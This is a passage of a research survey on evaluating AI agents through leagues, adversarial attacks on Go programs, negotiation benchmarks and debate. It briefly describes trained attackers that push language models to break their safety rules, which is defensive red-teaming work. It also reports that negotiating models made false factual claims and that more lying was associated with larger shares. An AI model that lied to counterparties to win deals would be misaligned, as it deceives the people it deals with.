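4. Add the new agent to the pool and play the matches missing from the matrix.
5. Go back to step 2.

The A-B-C pool, whose equilibrium mix is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, illustrates one round of this process. Suppose training against this mix produces D, which wins 90% of its matches against A, 30% against B and 50% against C. D then wins 0.4 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 62% against the mix, so the mix's exploitability is at least 12 points. Adding D to the pool changes the equilibrium to 25% A, 50% B and 25% D. C drops out of the mix and its equilibrium rating falls from zero to −0.075, although its results against A and B have not changed.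 The next agent trains against the new mix.

Other choices in step 2 give older methods. If all the weight goes on the newest agent, each agent learns only to beat the one before it, and in rock-paper-scissors this cycles forever. Equal weights on all past agents give fictitious play. In a two-player zero-sum game, a loop with equilibrium weights and exact best responses must end at an equilibrium of the full game, but it may have to go through every strategy first. With trained agents, the loop ends when training stops producing winners, which could mean either that it has reached an equilibrium or that the training wasn't good enough.

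Lanctot and colleagues point out that an agent trained only against an equilibrium mix may not learn how to play in situations that the mix never reaches, so they gave every agent in the pool a small minimum share of the mix. The loop also takes a lot of computation, because each new agent may have to relearn the basics and the payoff table grows quickly with the number of players.

### AlphaStar's league

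DeepMind used a related method in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a league with twelve agents in training. DeepMind regularly added frozen copies of these agents as new players, and the league grew to almost 900.

Three of the twelve were main agents, one for each of the game's three races (factions with different units). They spent about a third of their matches on self-play and most of the rest on past players, with extra weight on the ones that beat them. The weight on an opponent was (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the main agent's win rate against it. With *p* at 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. This rule makes the agent practise against a rare strategy that always wins,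 even though that strategy would hardly affect an average over past players.

The other nine agents were exploiters:

- Three main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents. Once they beat all three in more than 70% of matches, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset them to their starting point, a network that imitated human players.
- Six league exploiters trained against all past players to find weaknesses that the whole league shared. The league reset them only some of the time.

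An exploiter only had to find a strategy that worked against its opponents, even if it wasn't good at StarCraft in general. In smaller test runs, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824.

In another of the small runs, Elo ratings barely reflected a weakness. Agents trained by self-play alone reached 1519, close to the 1540 of agents that also practised against past players. But the self-play-only agents' lowest win rate against their own earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the other group. They had forgotten how to beat some old strategies.

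To evaluate the population, Vinyals and colleagues ran a round robin among all the saved players and computed its equilibrium at each point in training. The equilibrium put most of its weight on recent players, which suggests that the league was improving rather than cycling through the same strategies. They also tested players against validation agents that were trained to follow particular human strategies and kept out of the league. Over time, the main agents did better against these validation agents, while the main exploiters did worse.

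AlphaStar played people online under anonymous accounts and ranked above 99.8% of active players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches don't directly measure how easily opponents could exploit it over repeated games, because they didn't know they were playing AlphaStar and couldn't study it.

The exploiters' declining success is evidence of a more robust main agent only if the exploiters had enough training. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later attempt at league training on a smaller budget, reports that exploiters with fewer training steps were too weak to catch up with the main agent. A league like that could look robust because its exploiters were unable to find the main agent's weaknesses.

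### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against a frozen copy of it. Each attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the network's weights, and in the matches it could only make legal moves. It trained only on its own moves so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

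The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, choosing moves without looking ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all its next 1,000 games.

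The researchers trained a second attacker against the patched version of KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. This attacker won 97% of its games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

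Both attackers lost to amateurs. Since the attackers beat KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, the results form a cycle that includes one of the strongest players in the world. The spinning-top study suggests that cycles should be rare at that level. But this cycle also includes a very weak player, which nobody would normally enter in a tournament of top programs. Even if someone did, KataGo's average win rate would hide the problem. If KataGo won 99% of its matches against each of twenty rivals, adding this attacker would lower its average only to about 94%.

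A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The attack program also won 6% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had never trained against.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and it won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

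Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other defences as well as later versions of this one. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

| Program under attack | Positions per move | Attacker's win rate |
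|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same defender, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same defender and new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find the differences subtle and can defend against one variation about as easily as another, but the programs didn't generalise smoothly between them. With the defences in place, attacks required more resources, and the newly trained attacker failed once the nine-round defender searched more deeply. The defender also beat all eight earlier attackers in its series. A tournament with only those eight attackers would have made the problem look solved, which is why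 Tseng and colleagues judge a defence by training new attackers against it.

### Held-out partners and opponents

DeepMind's Melting Pot, a test suite released in 2021, places copies of a trained agent among background agents that DeepMind trained separately, rather than training an attacker for each agent or having the entrants play one another. Developers can train their agents in a game however they like, but without access to the background agents. In some tests the copies form the majority, and in others they join an established group. The score is the copies' average reward. Many of the games reward cooperation, so the background agents can be partners as well as opponents.

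Because the opponents are fixed, a new entrant can't change anyone else's score. The test also identifies agents that do well only with partners or opponents they know from training. But nobody chose the background agents to exploit a particular entrant, so a good score is weak evidence of how an agent would do in the worst case. Held-out agents can also become less useful over time if developers keep the designs that score well against them. AlphaStar's validation agents had the same strengths and weaknesses on a smaller scale.

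### Alpha-Kitten: a league checked from outside

Training leagues produce their own ratings, which can be used to pick the best agent. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared such ratings with a separate evaluation of 1.33 million games of two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The five training recipes, each run twice, differed in which agents the learner first copied and which opponents it then played. Each run lasted 1.25 million games and added a frozen copy of the learner to the pool every 10,000 games.

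Each run also updated an Elo rating for its learner during training. These ratings didn't match the ranking from the later, separate round robins, and Ananda Kumar didn't use them for any of the results. They weren't comparable between runs, because each learner had played a different pool of opponents. The learner also always moved first in training. In the round robin with alternating seats, the first player won 63% of games.

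Training win rates were also misleading. Among the five runs that used one of the two learning methods, the learner's win rate near the end of training ranged from 66% to 82%. The run at 66% produced the eventual champion, which had been playing harder opponents, many of them recent copies of itself.

For the evaluation, the ten best saved agents from each recipe played a 50-agent round robin, with 500 games per pair. The top 20 then played another round robin, with 2,000 games per pair. Ananda Kumar ranked them by Bradley-Terry rating, which gives the same order as games won, and by matches won, counting all the games between two agents as one match.

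| | A_grpo_final | Champion |
|---|---|---|
| Games won, top 20 | 53.9% (2nd) | 54.5% (1st) |
| Matches won, top 20 | 8 of 19 (9th) | 19 of 19 (1st) |
| Games won, all 50 | 58.5% (1st) | 57.0% (2nd) |
| Matches won, all 50 | 38 of 49 (8th) | 47 of 49 (1st) |
| Worst result, all 50 | 37% | 49% |

A_grpo_final came second of the 20 by games won and ninth by matches won. It took 65% of games in the eight matches it won and 46% in the eleven it lost, so its big wins outweighed a larger number of narrow losses. Which ranking to use depends on how opponents are chosen. A_grpo_final is the better choice for someone who will meet these 50 opponents equally often, but the champion is better if the opponent can choose which agent to send, since no agent in the pool beat the champion by more than a point or two.

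Ananda Kumar also reports that 15% of the groups of three among the top 20 formed cycles. That isn't strong evidence by itself, because equally good agents would form cycles about 25% of the time by chance. In 26 of the 190 pairs, the lower-rated agent won with a 95% interval that excluded an even score. This is better evidence, because chance would produce only about five such results if the higher-rated agent were at least as good in every pair.

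The top 20 agents also played four outside opponents: a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B. One training recipe had reserved at least 40% of its matchmaking for fixed opponents instead of copies of the learner. Its three agents ranked 16th, 17th and 20th by matches won, but they had the three highest win rates against the language models, at about 93%. Across all 20 agents, the correlation between the ranking by matches won and the ranking against the language models was −0.12.

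Some of that low correlation is expected, since all 20 were already strong and their scores against the language models differed by only about ten points. Each recipe also had just one random seed, so another run might rank the recipes differently. Still, the result fits the simple explanation that agents trained mostly against copies of themselves get good at beating agents like themselves.

### What carries over to language models

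The definition of exploitability applies unchanged to language models, at least in a debate with one winner. In negotiation, however, an opponent that refuses every offer leaves any negotiator with nothing, so the worst possible opponent makes all agents look equally bad. It is more useful to train the attacker to maximise its own payoff and then measure how much the other side loses.

The easiest exploiter to build is a language model with a prompt and no further training. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in this role: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots whose patterns an attentive player could exploit. The strongest models won more often than people did and could beat more complicated bots. This shows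 that prompted models can find a weakness by watching an opponent, at least when the opponent is a simple bot with three possible moves.

The two language models did much worse in Exploding Kittens, winning only 10.5% and 13.3% of their games against the trained agents. Qwen3-30B did no better than even against a player that moved at random. One of the game's strongest moves is to pass an attack back with extra turns added. The trained agents did this in 32% of their attacks and the language models in less than 4%, although the rule was in the prompt. So when a prompted model fails to beat an agent, this is only weak evidence that the agent is hard to beat.

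Developers have trained attackers against language models mainly in safety testing, where the attacker tries to get a model to break its rules. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained for this through self-play. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender against each other. In one set of tests, this cut the trained attacker's success rate from 56% against the original model to 11% against the defended one. GCG, a separate attack method, still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. As in Go, testing only with the attacker from the defender's own training would have underestimated the remaining weaknesses.

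Researchers have also tried individual parts of the population methods. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models generate the policies for a response-oracle loop. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a search for situations where an agent fails, which avoids the need to train an attacker. But none of these studies trains attackers against a fixed negotiator, debater or persuader, adds them to the pool, and repeats the process until new attackers stop winning.

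The amount of computing needed is one obstacle to these searches. The ring attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single graphics processor of the time, and AlphaStar's league used about 17,000 chip-days. In a negotiation between language models, every message requires running a large model, and many providers charge for it. The Go attacker could also query its target's network while planning each move, whereas someone attacking a commercial model usually sees only its replies.

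The space of possible messages is also enormous. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, while a model that chooses each word or word fragment from a list of 50,000 has about 10²³⁵ possible messages of just 50 pieces. Almost all of those messages are gibberish, and a language model can already write sensible ones, so an attacker built from one has a much smaller space to search. AlphaStar's agents had a similar advantage because they started by imitating people and didn't have to discover whole strategies at random. But an attacker that starts from a language model may stay close to normal conversation and miss the most effective tactics, which can be as strange as the ring attack on KataGo.

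Providers may also update a deployed model, its instructions or its tools, and each change creates a new agent that may need a new attacker. Rerunning the old attack isn't enough, because a patch can stop that attack without removing the weakness, as happened with KataGo. Evaluators should therefore report the exact version tested, the kind of attacker, and how much training or how many attempts the attacker had.

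A tournament organiser with a small budget could still commission a few dozen exploiter prompts, let the prompt writers read the target's past matches, and report the target's worst result. The most successful prompt should then play a new set of matches, because some of its success will be luck. If 50 prompts each play 40 matches against a target that has an even chance of winning each match, the best prompt will typically win about 68% of its matches.

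## Negotiation tournaments

A negotiation score should reflect more than which side did better, because both sides can gain from a deal, and they both lose out if they fail to agree.

A negotiator's outside option is whatever it gets if the talks fail. Its surplus is the value of the deal minus the value of that option. The two sides' surpluses add up to the total surplus, and an agent's share is its own surplus divided by the total. In the earlier haggling example, where the seller's limit is $400 and the buyer's is $600, every deal creates a total surplus of $200. At $550 the seller gets $150 of it, a 75% share.

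When a negotiation covers several issues, the total surplus depends on the terms. For example, a candidate and a recruiter might have to agree on a city and a start date. The candidate values its preferred city at 60 points and a late start at 20. The recruiter values its own preferred city at 20 and an early start at 60. Walking away is worth 5 points to each.

If the candidate gets the city and the recruiter gets the start date, each earns 60 points, for a surplus of 55 and a share of 50%. If the candidate instead insists on the late start and agrees to split its time between the two cities, it earns 50 points and the recruiter earns 10, which leaves surpluses of 45 and 5. The candidate's share rises to 90%, but its score falls by 10 points.

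Failed deals can have the same effect. A tough seller that takes 75% of the $200 but closes only 60% of its negotiations earns $90 on average, while a flexible seller that takes half and closes 95% earns $95.

### How PieArena chose its models

PieArena uses business-school exercises in which every possible deal has a numerical value. To choose the models, Zhu and colleagues screened 326 chat models available through the provider OpenRouter, of which 232 responded reliably. Each of these played six negotiations against itself over a building site, where the buyer's and seller's requirements were incompatible. The 149 models that walked away every time went on to six negotiations over a job offer. Only 20 of them reached a valid deal that beat both sides' outside options all six times.

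The researchers then removed models that were unstable, slow or nearly identical to another, and added new ones as they came out. The final 13 were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast and ERNIE 4.5. The newest, GPT-5.2, dates from December 2025, so the standings are out of date.

Cross-play used three scenarios, with up to six rounds of free-form messages in each:

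- Service Quote, where a homeowner and a contractor haggle over one price
- Hire Talent, a job offer with seven issues
- IP License, where an inventor and a firm agree on an upfront payment and a bonus that depends on regulatory approval, which the inventor thinks is much more likely than the firm does

Every ordered pair of models played each scenario six times, and each model spoke first in half of those games. The 156 ordered pairs produced 936 negotiations per scenario. Any two models met only 12 times per scenario, which is enough for a joint rating but not for a precise payoff matrix.

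### A Bradley-Terry model for shares

A binary Bradley-Terry fit would record only which side got more than half of the surplus, so a 51% share would count the same as 95%. Zhu and colleagues instead model the share itself with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If model *i* plays the scenario's first role against model *j*, the log-odds of its expected share μ are

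θᵢ − θⱼ + γ*x* + φₛ

Here θ is a model's rating, and *x* is 1 if *i* speaks first and −1 if *j* does. The effect of speaking first is γ, and the advantage of the first role in scenario *s* is φₛ. Actual shares vary around μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + κₛ), so a larger κₛ means less scatter.

The gap between two ratings therefore predicts each model's share of the surplus rather than its chance of winning. GPT-5 came first overall with 0.222 and ERNIE 4.5 came last with −0.357, so the formula predicts that GPT-5 would get about 64% of the surplus against ERNIE 4.5. The estimate for γ was −0.109, which means that the model that spoke first got about 47% against an equally rated opponent. Roles mattered more than speaking order. In Service Quote, the model in one role got 62% of the surplus when the two models were equally rated.

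To compare rating methods, the researchers hid a tenth of the negotiations at a time and predicted the missing shares.

| Method | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|
| Running Elo | 16.9 points |
| Binary Bradley-Terry | 16.5 points |
| Binary Bradley-Terry, recalibrated to predict shares | 15.6 points |
| Beta model without speaker and role terms | 15.9 points |
| Full Beta model | 13.8 points |

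The full model clearly predicts best, but most of the improvement comes from the speaker and role terms. Without them, the Beta model does slightly worse than the recalibrated binary one. Zhu and colleagues don't report a binary model with the same terms, so it's impossible to tell from the table how much the Beta distribution itself contributes. Because the schedule already balanced roles and speaking order, the extra terms probably improve predictions of single negotiations more than they change the ranking.

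### Three scenarios, three rankings

The models' order depended heavily on the scenario. These are some of their ranks without added scaffolding:

| Model | Service Quote | Hire Talent | IP License |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1st | 3rd | 8th |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2nd | 6th | 1st |
| GPT-5.2 | 3rd | 11th | 5th |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7th | 2nd | 10th |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11th | 1st | 2nd |

Zhu and colleagues pool Hire Talent and IP License into a multi-issue ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 leads that ranking but ranks 11th in price haggling. The intervals around its two ratings are far apart, so the difference is too large to be noise. The multi-issue and single-issue rankings correlate at only 0.33.

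But the number of issues can't be the whole explanation, because the two multi-issue scenarios correlate even less with each other (0.22). They may test different skills, since Hire Talent rewards trading one term for another and IP License rewards reasoning about probabilities. Three scenarios are too few to tell which differences would carry over to a fourth.

The pooled ranking also weights the scenarios unequally. Shares varied much more in Hire Talent than in IP License, so each Hire Talent negotiation has less weight in the fit. Judging by the width of the intervals, one IP License negotiation counted about as much as three in Hire Talent. This weighting is sensible if both scenarios measure the same skill. If they measure different skills, the pooled ranking mostly reflects results in IP License. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, placed second in one scenario and tenth in the other, but seventh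 in the pooled ranking.

### Adding scaffolding

Zhu and colleagues also tested every model with scaffolding that added two private steps before each message, one to summarise the offers so far and infer the other side's priorities, and one to plan the next move. The models ranked differently with scaffolding. In the multi-issue ranking, ERNIE 4.5 rose from 12th to 7th and Grok 3 from 3rd to 1st, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 5th to 11th. In the overall ranking, GPT-5.2 fell from 3rd to 9th.

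These changes don't show how much the scaffolding helped, because either both models in a match had it or neither did. A model could rise because it gained more than its rivals, or lost less. Measuring the benefit to one side would require matches between agents with scaffolding and agents without it.

The better evidence comes from mirror-play, in which each model negotiated SnyderMed, another job offer, 20 times. Scaffolding significantly raised average efficiency, the total surplus as a percentage of the largest possible, for six of the 13 models. These averages include only negotiations that ended in a deal, but the last column below counts a failed negotiation as zero.

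| Model | Efficiency when they agreed | Deals out of 20 | Efficiency over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% → 90% | 19 → 20 | 76% → 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84% → 93% | 18 → 18 | 76% → 84% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 81% → 89% | 16 → 16 | 65% → 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81% → 90% | 18 → 16 | 72% → 72% |
| Grok 3 | 85% → 96% | 19 → 15 | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% → 86% | 20 → 12 | 75% → 52% |

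Three of the six improvements disappear. Grok 3's loss of four deals could be chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss of eight is unlikely to be. Some of these failures may be recording errors, because a deal counted only if both copies recorded identical terms at the end.

Knowing what the other side wants may also be less useful than the scaffolding's designers assume. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, 100 times per condition. When they told the seller what the buyer cared about, the buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse. The seller correctly identified the buyer's priorities in its reasoning, but used them to accommodate the buyer rather than to ask for something in return. The final agreements correlated much more closely with the first price either side proposed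 than with the agents' priorities.

### The comparison with business students

PieArena includes 167 negotiations with people, most of them MBA or other business students at the end of a negotiation course. When 23 pairs of students negotiated SnyderMed with each other, they reached 87% of the possible surplus on average. In mirror-play without scaffolding, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did significantly better than the students, and six models did significantly worse.

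Students also negotiated directly with GPT-5. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus over 68 deals. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the result combines its skill with any advantage of that role. In Service Quote, role alone produced a 62–38 split, so a role advantage could explain GPT-5's whole lead.

The Hire Talent comparison is cleaner because each side played both roles equally often. The students, who had just taken a lesson on trading one issue against another, took 54% over 40 deals, with an interval from 45% to 63%. That interval rules out a large advantage for GPT-5 but is consistent with a small lead for either side.

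### What a rating by share leaves out

A rating based on shares of the surplus leaves out failed negotiations, because they have no surplus to divide. An agent can therefore make extreme demands and often fail to reach a deal without lowering its rating, provided it does well in the deals it closes. The table shows five of the agents with scaffolding in the two multi-issue scenarios. Its last column counts a failed negotiation as a share of zero.

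| Agent | Rank by rating | Share per deal | Deals closed | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 1st | 57% | 85% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2nd | 60% | 94% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5th | 58% | 95% | 55% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7th | 53% | 76% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12th | 46% | 95% | 44% |

Grok 3 has the highest rating, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro do better when failures are counted. ERNIE 4.5 also drops below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is five ranks lower by rating. Even the last column doesn't measure earnings, because it ignores the size of the total surplus in each deal.

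Adding the deal rate as a separate target wouldn't solve the problem, since an agent can raise it by accepting bad deals. With scaffolding, GPT-4.1 closed 97% of its multi-issue negotiations, but about one in ten of those deals was worth less to the model than its outside option.

Shares of the surplus put dollars and points on one scale, and they add up to 100%, which the Bradley-Terry formula requires. An organiser who cares about earnings could instead divide each agent's surplus by the largest total surplus the scenario allows, and score a failed deal as zero. The two sides' scores would no longer add up to a constant, so each agent would need two numbers, one for its own earnings and one for its opponents' earnings against it. An agent that is good at finding joint gains would score high on both.

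Shares also don't show how an agent got its result. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 count false factual claims in the transcripts, and its counts correlated at 0.76 with those of human annotators. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, each extra lie per message, relative to the opponent, was associated with a share about 3 points higher. Another model gave agents a reputation score, estimating how suitable they would be for repeat business, and agents with better scores took smaller shares. The correlation between lying and higher shares doesn't show that one caused the other. But the agents had no record of earlier deals, so a liar couldn't lose future business, as it might in a real market.

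### The freight-market tournament

In most negotiation tournaments, two agents meet alone and any deal they reach is final. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, from November 2026, puts them in a simulated freight market where they can lose a deal to a rival. The same nine agent designs played both shippers, who need goods moved, and carriers, who move them. Every shipper negotiated a price with every carrier at the same time, in up to 12 turns. A matching procedure then paired each shipper with at most one carrier, giving shippers the lowest prices and carriers the highest ones as far as possible. A carrier could agree on prices with several shippers and still get no work, which scored zero.

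The nine designs ranged from hand-written rules to agents trained by reinforcement learning. They played 400 negotiations with all nine on each side. In two further conditions, the organisers removed two designs from one side so the other side had to compete harder. They removed each of the 36 possible pairs in turn, for 12 negotiations per pair, so every design missed the same number of negotiations. The table shows how often five of the carriers got a match and their average margin per negotiation, including those where they went unmatched.

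| Carrier | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML2, trained to imitate another agent | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| RL, trained in isolated negotiations | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| OPT, which calculates the best offer | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| RL2, trained against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| R, simple rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

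No design came first in every condition and role. In the balanced market, ML2, RL, OPT and OPT2 (a more elaborate version of OPT) were statistically tied for first among carriers. RL beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but its match rate fell from 62% in the balanced market to 16% when shippers were scarce. Its training rewarded it for the price of each deal and never included a rival who might offer the shipper a lower price.

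RL's collapse shows that an agent can get better terms and still earn less. When shippers were scarce, RL made roughly $255 on each matched deal, compared with about $99 for OPT. But OPT found work nearly five times as often, so it earned almost twice as much per negotiation. R, by contrast, nearly always found work but lost money on average.

RL2 learned to avoid losing matches, but it conceded too much. As a shipper, it earned significantly less than all eight rivals in two of the three conditions. In one game the researchers traced, it opened close to the worst price it was allowed to accept, and the carriers agreed at once. The researchers blame a mismatch between training and deployment, because RL2's input about its other negotiations never changed in training, so it couldn't learn to use that information. The rewards may also have encouraged it to settle early. In training, RL2 lost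 half a point for a failed negotiation, while RL lost nothing, and the best possible deal earned RL2 only one point.

The shipper results distinguish the designs much less clearly than the carrier results do. In the balanced market, all eight significant differences involved RL2, and there were none when carriers were scarce. R, the worst carrier, had the second-highest average profit as a shipper, so even the advantage of sophisticated designs over simple rules depended on the role.

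### Old language models against purpose-built agents

The same study added nine language models to a smaller version of the market, one at a time, alongside R, OPT2 and ML2. The models were small or fairly old by November 2026. They had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families, released between mid-2024 and January 2025. The researchers ran compressed versions on one workstation, with a fixed prompt, for 40 negotiations per role.

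The language models lost 32 of their 36 comparisons with OPT2 and ML2, and the other four were inconclusive. They lost ten comparisons with R and won four, and another four were inconclusive. Two of the four wins came from models that rarely found work. An unmatched carrier scores zero, and R lost about $61 per negotiation, so an agent could beat R by doing nothing.

As a shipper, Llama 3.3 70B had the highest average profit of any participant, $1,264, though its lead over the purpose-built agents was not significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a model of the same size, got a match in only 2.5% of negotiations because its replies usually took longer than the 90-second limit on that hardware. A ranking would put it near the bottom because it was slow, regardless of how well it negotiates.

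These results are weak evidence about current language models. The format also kept the models from using their main strength, because agents could only name a price, accept or reject, and could not explain, persuade or bluff in words. The researchers work for a company that develops automated freight negotiation, so they have an interest in the comparison. The study's most useful lesson is that tournaments should include purpose-built agents, which are cheap to run. Without OPT2 and ML2 in the pool, the results would not have shown that the language models were well below what simple software could achieve.

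### The automated negotiation competitions

Researchers learned some of these lessons before language models could negotiate. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010–2015* describes an annual contest, founded in 2010, for programs that bargain over several issues without knowing their opponents' preferences. The programs exchange structured offers rather than conversing.

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) used evolutionary game theory to reanalyse the 2011 contest, which had 18 entrants. Like alpha-Rank, this method lets participants switch to strategies that are doing better. The most adaptive strategies were robust against different opponents but did not necessarily win. The researchers also recommend looking at a strategy's basin of attraction, the set of starting populations from which it would eventually take over.

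A small example shows how this can differ from a tournament score. Suppose strategy X earns 50 against itself and 20 against Y, while Y earns 30 against X and 35 against itself. If X makes up a fraction *p* of the population, X earns 20 + 30*p* on average and Y earns 35 − 5*p*. X does better whenever *p* is above 43%, so it takes over from 57% of the starting values of *p*. In a tournament where fewer than 43% of entrants play X, Y would finish first.

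A good result in the competition didn't always hold under other conditions either. The agent DoNA came second in 2014, but *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that every other agent outperformed it in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios. Either change could be responsible.

The most awkward result for the competition was that a very simple strategy called MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from four years of it. Dave de Jonge showed this in 2022, according to *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*. MiCRO ranks all possible deals by their value to itself and starts by proposing the best. Whenever the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO moves one step down its list, and otherwise it concedes nothing more. It doesn't try to learn the opponent's preferences.

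MiCRO succeeded because the test scenarios were too easy. In the competition's classic scenarios, the value of a deal is the sum of fixed values for each term, and regularities in those values let MiCRO get good deals without modelling its opponent. The competition was meant to encourage agents that learn and adapt, but agents didn't need to learn or adapt to do well in its scenarios. Organisers found this out only when someone entered a strategy simple enough that it should have lost, and adding more entrants wouldn't have revealed it if they had all been sophisticated.

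### Reproducing a benchmark for group negotiations

A similar check exposed problems in a well-known test of language models, the scoreable-games benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Six parties negotiate five issues of a construction project, and one model plays all six, making this group mirror-play. Each party has a private score for every option and a minimum total it should accept. The final proposal succeeds if at least five parties get their minimum, including the two with a veto.

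In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with other models and found that the models' ranking changed from game to game. The table gives the percentage of successes in 20 runs.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
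| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral Small's lead over Qwen in Game 2 could easily be due to chance, since there were only 20 runs. Its failure in Game 3 is not due to chance, because both other models succeeded in more than half of their runs. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues conclude that the benchmark doesn't support an objective comparison of models.

They also tried 16 versions of the prompt, leaving out different instructions. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, and Qwen's from 80% to 95%. The researchers warn that the choice of prompt could reverse a ranking, but Qwen was ahead with every version. The ranking did reverse when success meant a deal that all six parties could accept, rather than five. Across all 16 versions, GPT-4o mini produced such a deal in 27 of 320 runs, and Qwen in 5.

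As with MiCRO, a simple program was hard to beat. Each party in this baseline changed the latest proposal in its own favor, one issue at a time in random order, until the proposal met that party's minimum. In the base game, 47% of the program's runs ended in a deal that all six parties could accept, compared with 10% of GPT-4o's. Of the 14 models that the researchers ran themselves, only two, both versions of DeepSeek-R1, did better on this measure.

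## Debate tournaments and the judge's part in them

A judge decides who wins a debate, so the result depends on the judge as well as on the two debaters, the question and the side each debater argues. Organisers can largely average out the effects of question and side by using many questions and having the debaters swap sides. Most tournaments use a single judge, however, whose preferences affect every result. In Cao and Zhao's debates about exam questions, for example, GPT-4o judged every match. A debater's rating is therefore specific to the judge, and another judge could rank the debaters differently from the same transcripts.

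### Persuading the judge and finding the truth

Much of the research on debate comes from AI safety. Researchers hope that a person could supervise more knowledgeable AI systems by having two of them argue for opposite answers. This works only if the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood. These studies use questions with known answers, so researchers can measure how often the judge picks the right answer as well as how often each debater wins.

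A debater can have two ratings, C for when it defends the right answer and I for when it defends the wrong one. In mirror-play, the Elo formula then gives the judge's chance of picking the right answer as

1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400))

Only the gap between the two ratings matters, as these invented debaters show.

| Debater | Rating when right | Rating when wrong | Average | Judge's accuracy in mirror-play |
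|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 150 | 100 | 125 | 57% |
| Y | 80 | −70 | 5 | 70% |

X is much more persuasive than Y, but the judge is right more often when listening to copies of Y than to copies of X. So the rating formula doesn't determine whether better debaters make a judge more accurate.

### A tournament with known answers

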